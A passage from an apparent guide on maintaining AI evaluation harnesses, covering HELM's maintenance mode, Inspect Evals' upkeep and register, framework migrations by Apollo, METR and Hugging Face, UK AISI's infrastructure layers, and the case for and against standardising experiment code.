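because a crash destroys half an interval on average. The loss is smallest at τ = √(2δM). With two-minute saves and one crash a day, that means saving about every 76 minutes. The half-hour fine-tunes in part (b) can simply start again, but the formula is useful for a stage of further pretraining that takes days.

### Upkeep

A standing experiment can stop working even if nobody changes it. For example, many of HELM's scenarios and models depend on outside services that may change or close. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it on a best-effort basis since June 1, 2026, and will add no features or new leaderboard results. They expect the core software to work for an extended period, but recommend testing scenarios and models before use.

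HELM's maintainers still accept widely used models and scenarios, repairs for changed services and fixes for significant bugs. They don't want "homebrew" scenarios or minor fine-tunes, and they would see a team's own alignment experiment as one of these. The licence allows a team to keep its experiment in a private copy of HELM, but the team then takes over the upkeep.

Inspect Evals needed a lot of upkeep while it was still growing. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) covers eight months of work on more than 70 evaluations. Contributors had to show that a new implementation matched the published result to within 5%. Mismatches were fairly common because the original researchers often hadn't published settings such as the temperature. Someone also had to repeat the manual tests whenever an implementation changed.

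To save money, contributors often checked only a random subset, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data. That makes the 5% rule a weak check. If the true score is 70%, the subset has 100 questions, and the rule allows a difference of 5 percentage points, the standard error is 4.6 points. A perfect implementation would then fail about 28% of the time, and one with a 3-point fault would pass just over 60% of the time. A team rerunning its own experiment can check more reliably by comparing answers prompt by prompt with the reference model's saved ones.

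Abbas and colleagues also give a rule for how often to repeat each question. They ask 100 questions ten times each, then choose the number of repeats K so that

(average variance within a question) / K ≪ variance between the questions' averages

If the variance is 0.10 within questions and 0.12 between them, five repeats of each question reduce the within-question term to 0.02, and further repeats add little. The team could use the same calculation to decide how many attempts to run at each honeypot.

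By September 2025 the collection had more than 90 evaluations. In a funding proposal, Arcadia Impact estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week, to answer most bug reports and code submissions promptly, or about 45 minutes per evaluation. It had fewer than 45 hours. Some evaluations had stopped working after Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0, and the proposal also describes evaluations that change behaviour without anyone noticing. Arcadia Impact had reason to stress the workload when asking for funding, but later events support its account.

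On May 8, 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. *About the Register* explains that dependency conflicts had become too hard to manage with 120 evaluations in one package, because each evaluation needs fixed software versions while users want one easy installation. New evaluations now live in their creators' own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists them in a register. Each installs separately, so updating one can't break another. By November, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the project accepted code changes only from pre-approved contributors and asked everyone else to report faults with logs attached.

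A small team can copy this arrangement by keeping the probe and the fine-tuning experiment in separate repositories.

The team should also test the suite between releases, or it will have to deal with several months of software changes and a new architecture at once. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* recommends automatic tests with a mock model, which returns fixed replies and needs no GPU, followed by a real run on about ten samples. For the running example, the team could run the mock tests after every code change and the full controls on the reference model once a month. A monthly run of steps 3 to 5 would take about 7 GPU-hours, or $14. When a control fails, the team has to search at most a month of changes for the cause.

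### Adopt a framework or build one

Apollo Research had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework when it switched to Inspect in November 2024, after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes the drawbacks it expected. Apollo would lose control over design decisions such as strict type checking (automatic checks on what kind of data each function accepts), which its own framework had and Inspect lacked. New features would arrive more slowly, and moving its existing tests might take weeks. Apollo switched because Inspect already met its needs, would probably gain features that would take Apollo months to build, and had developers who often answered complex questions within hours.

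Apollo mostly tests how models behave as agents, which Inspect handles well, so Apollo's experience is weaker evidence for a team that works on model internals. Apollo hoped for interpretability tooling, among other features, and vLLM-Lens arrived about 17 months later.

METR made a similar change. It is winding down development of its own tool, and METR's *Vivaria* recommends Inspect for new projects instead. METR still builds a lot of software around Inspect. METR's *Hawk* describes a platform that runs evaluations in isolated containers, manages credentials, collects logs and loads the results into a database. One file defines a grid of tasks, agents and models, and the example in METR's *Running Evaluations* pins the task package to an exact commit.

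Hugging Face put Inspect inside its own harness, lighteval, and gave the aim in *Adds inspectai* as "Offloading backend implementation and maintenance". A month later, *lighteval 0.13.0* (Habib, Fourrier and Wolf, 2025) listed Inspect as the preferred way to run evaluations, though the older backends remained.

When NathanHB (2025) proposed the change, a reviewer noticed that one task's new version used a different prompt from the old one. The reviewer also objected to having two ways to launch evaluations, since it would be unclear which was authoritative. NathanHB answered that merging them would be messy and that only the new way would remain in the end. Because prompts can change in such a move, a team that moves a standing experiment to another harness should treat it as a new task version and run its reference model on both harnesses.

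### The layers around a harness

A harness is only part of what a team has to maintain. In June 2026 UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure behind its tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes five layers:

| Layer | What it provides | Use in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | The test framework, Inspect | The broad questions and the probe's scorer |
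| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the work | Running the insecure code that fine-tuned models write |
| Connect | Audit and cost control for calls to model providers | Calls to a hosted grader |
| Run | Machines, data and compute for researchers | Fitting probes and reading logs |
| Scale | Inference on supercomputers for the largest open models | Capturing activations from trillion-parameter models |

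Teams can adopt the layers separately. A small team probably needs isolation first, because the test for insecure code may involve running that code. It can track its spending on a hosted grader in a spreadsheet. None of the five layers covers training, so part (b) would still need its own training stage.

### The case against standardising

Critics can argue that research code changes too fast for shared frameworks. A researcher who is still deciding which tokens to average shouldn't have to fit each attempt into a task, a solver and a scorer, or wait for outside maintainers to add a feature. The frameworks also change. METR is winding down Vivaria, HELM has stopped growing, and Inspect Evals replaced its contribution process within two years.

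A notebook with plain hooks is enough for exploratory work, where most ideas fail. The case for a harness is stronger once the team has decided to repeat an experiment, because its definition is then supposed to stop changing. A reasonable time to move an experiment into a harness is just before running it on a second model. If the move takes three days and saves one day per model, the team recovers the time after three models. The team can depend less on any one framework by keeping the data, prompts and scoring rules in plain files, with only a thin layer of Inspect code.

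A shared interface can also shape what people study. Adding a residual-stream probe to Inspect now takes a few lines of code, while an experiment on attention heads may need weeks of engineering, so researchers short of time will tend to choose the probe. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain shared evaluations, acknowledge that standardising could stifle new methods, create a monoculture that misses important capabilities, and spread one implementation's errors to everyone who uses it.

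Extensions only partly answer this objection. vLLM-Lens gave Inspect a new kind of access, but someone has to build each such extension, and Blum and colleagues' survey suggests that a sizeable minority of published methods need more than the residual stream. The critics are right about circuit analysis, gradient-based methods and changes to attention, for which custom code in TransformerLens or plain PyTorch is the better choice. The results can still go into the same log format, so that they can be compared with a later model's.

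The newest objection is that coding agents can rewrite custom code quickly. If an agent can write a new test script for each model in an hour, the N × M scripts that harnesses were built to avoid no longer seem so bad. Even vLLM-Lens reports that agents could add hooks fairly easily.

Agents make code easier to write, but someone still has to check that it is correct. The maintainers of Inspect Evals encourage contributors to use agents but think agents currently work best in partnership with a person. They require a human to review and test all production code. A new script can also contain a plausible choice that nobody asked for, such as a different denominator. However, agents can also do much of the migration work that Apollo worried about.

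The objection is stronger when the team has a saved answer to check the new code against. If an agent rewrites a scorer, the team can run the old and new versions on the same saved transcripts and look at every disagreement, so throwaway code is fine. Log converters and plotting scripts are similar.

When a new architecture arrives, the team has no saved answers to check its backend against, because nobody has run that model before. The team can only compare the backend with another one, and a widely used engine helps because other people are also looking for its bugs. Training code is the hardest to check. A rewritten script could shift the rate of harmful answers by several points, and a single run couldn't distinguish that shift from the effect of the seed. If the spread between seeds is 6 points, even three fine-tunes from each version would reliably reveal only a shift of about 14 points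 or more. The team should therefore change its training code as rarely as it can, even if an agent could rewrite it cheaply.
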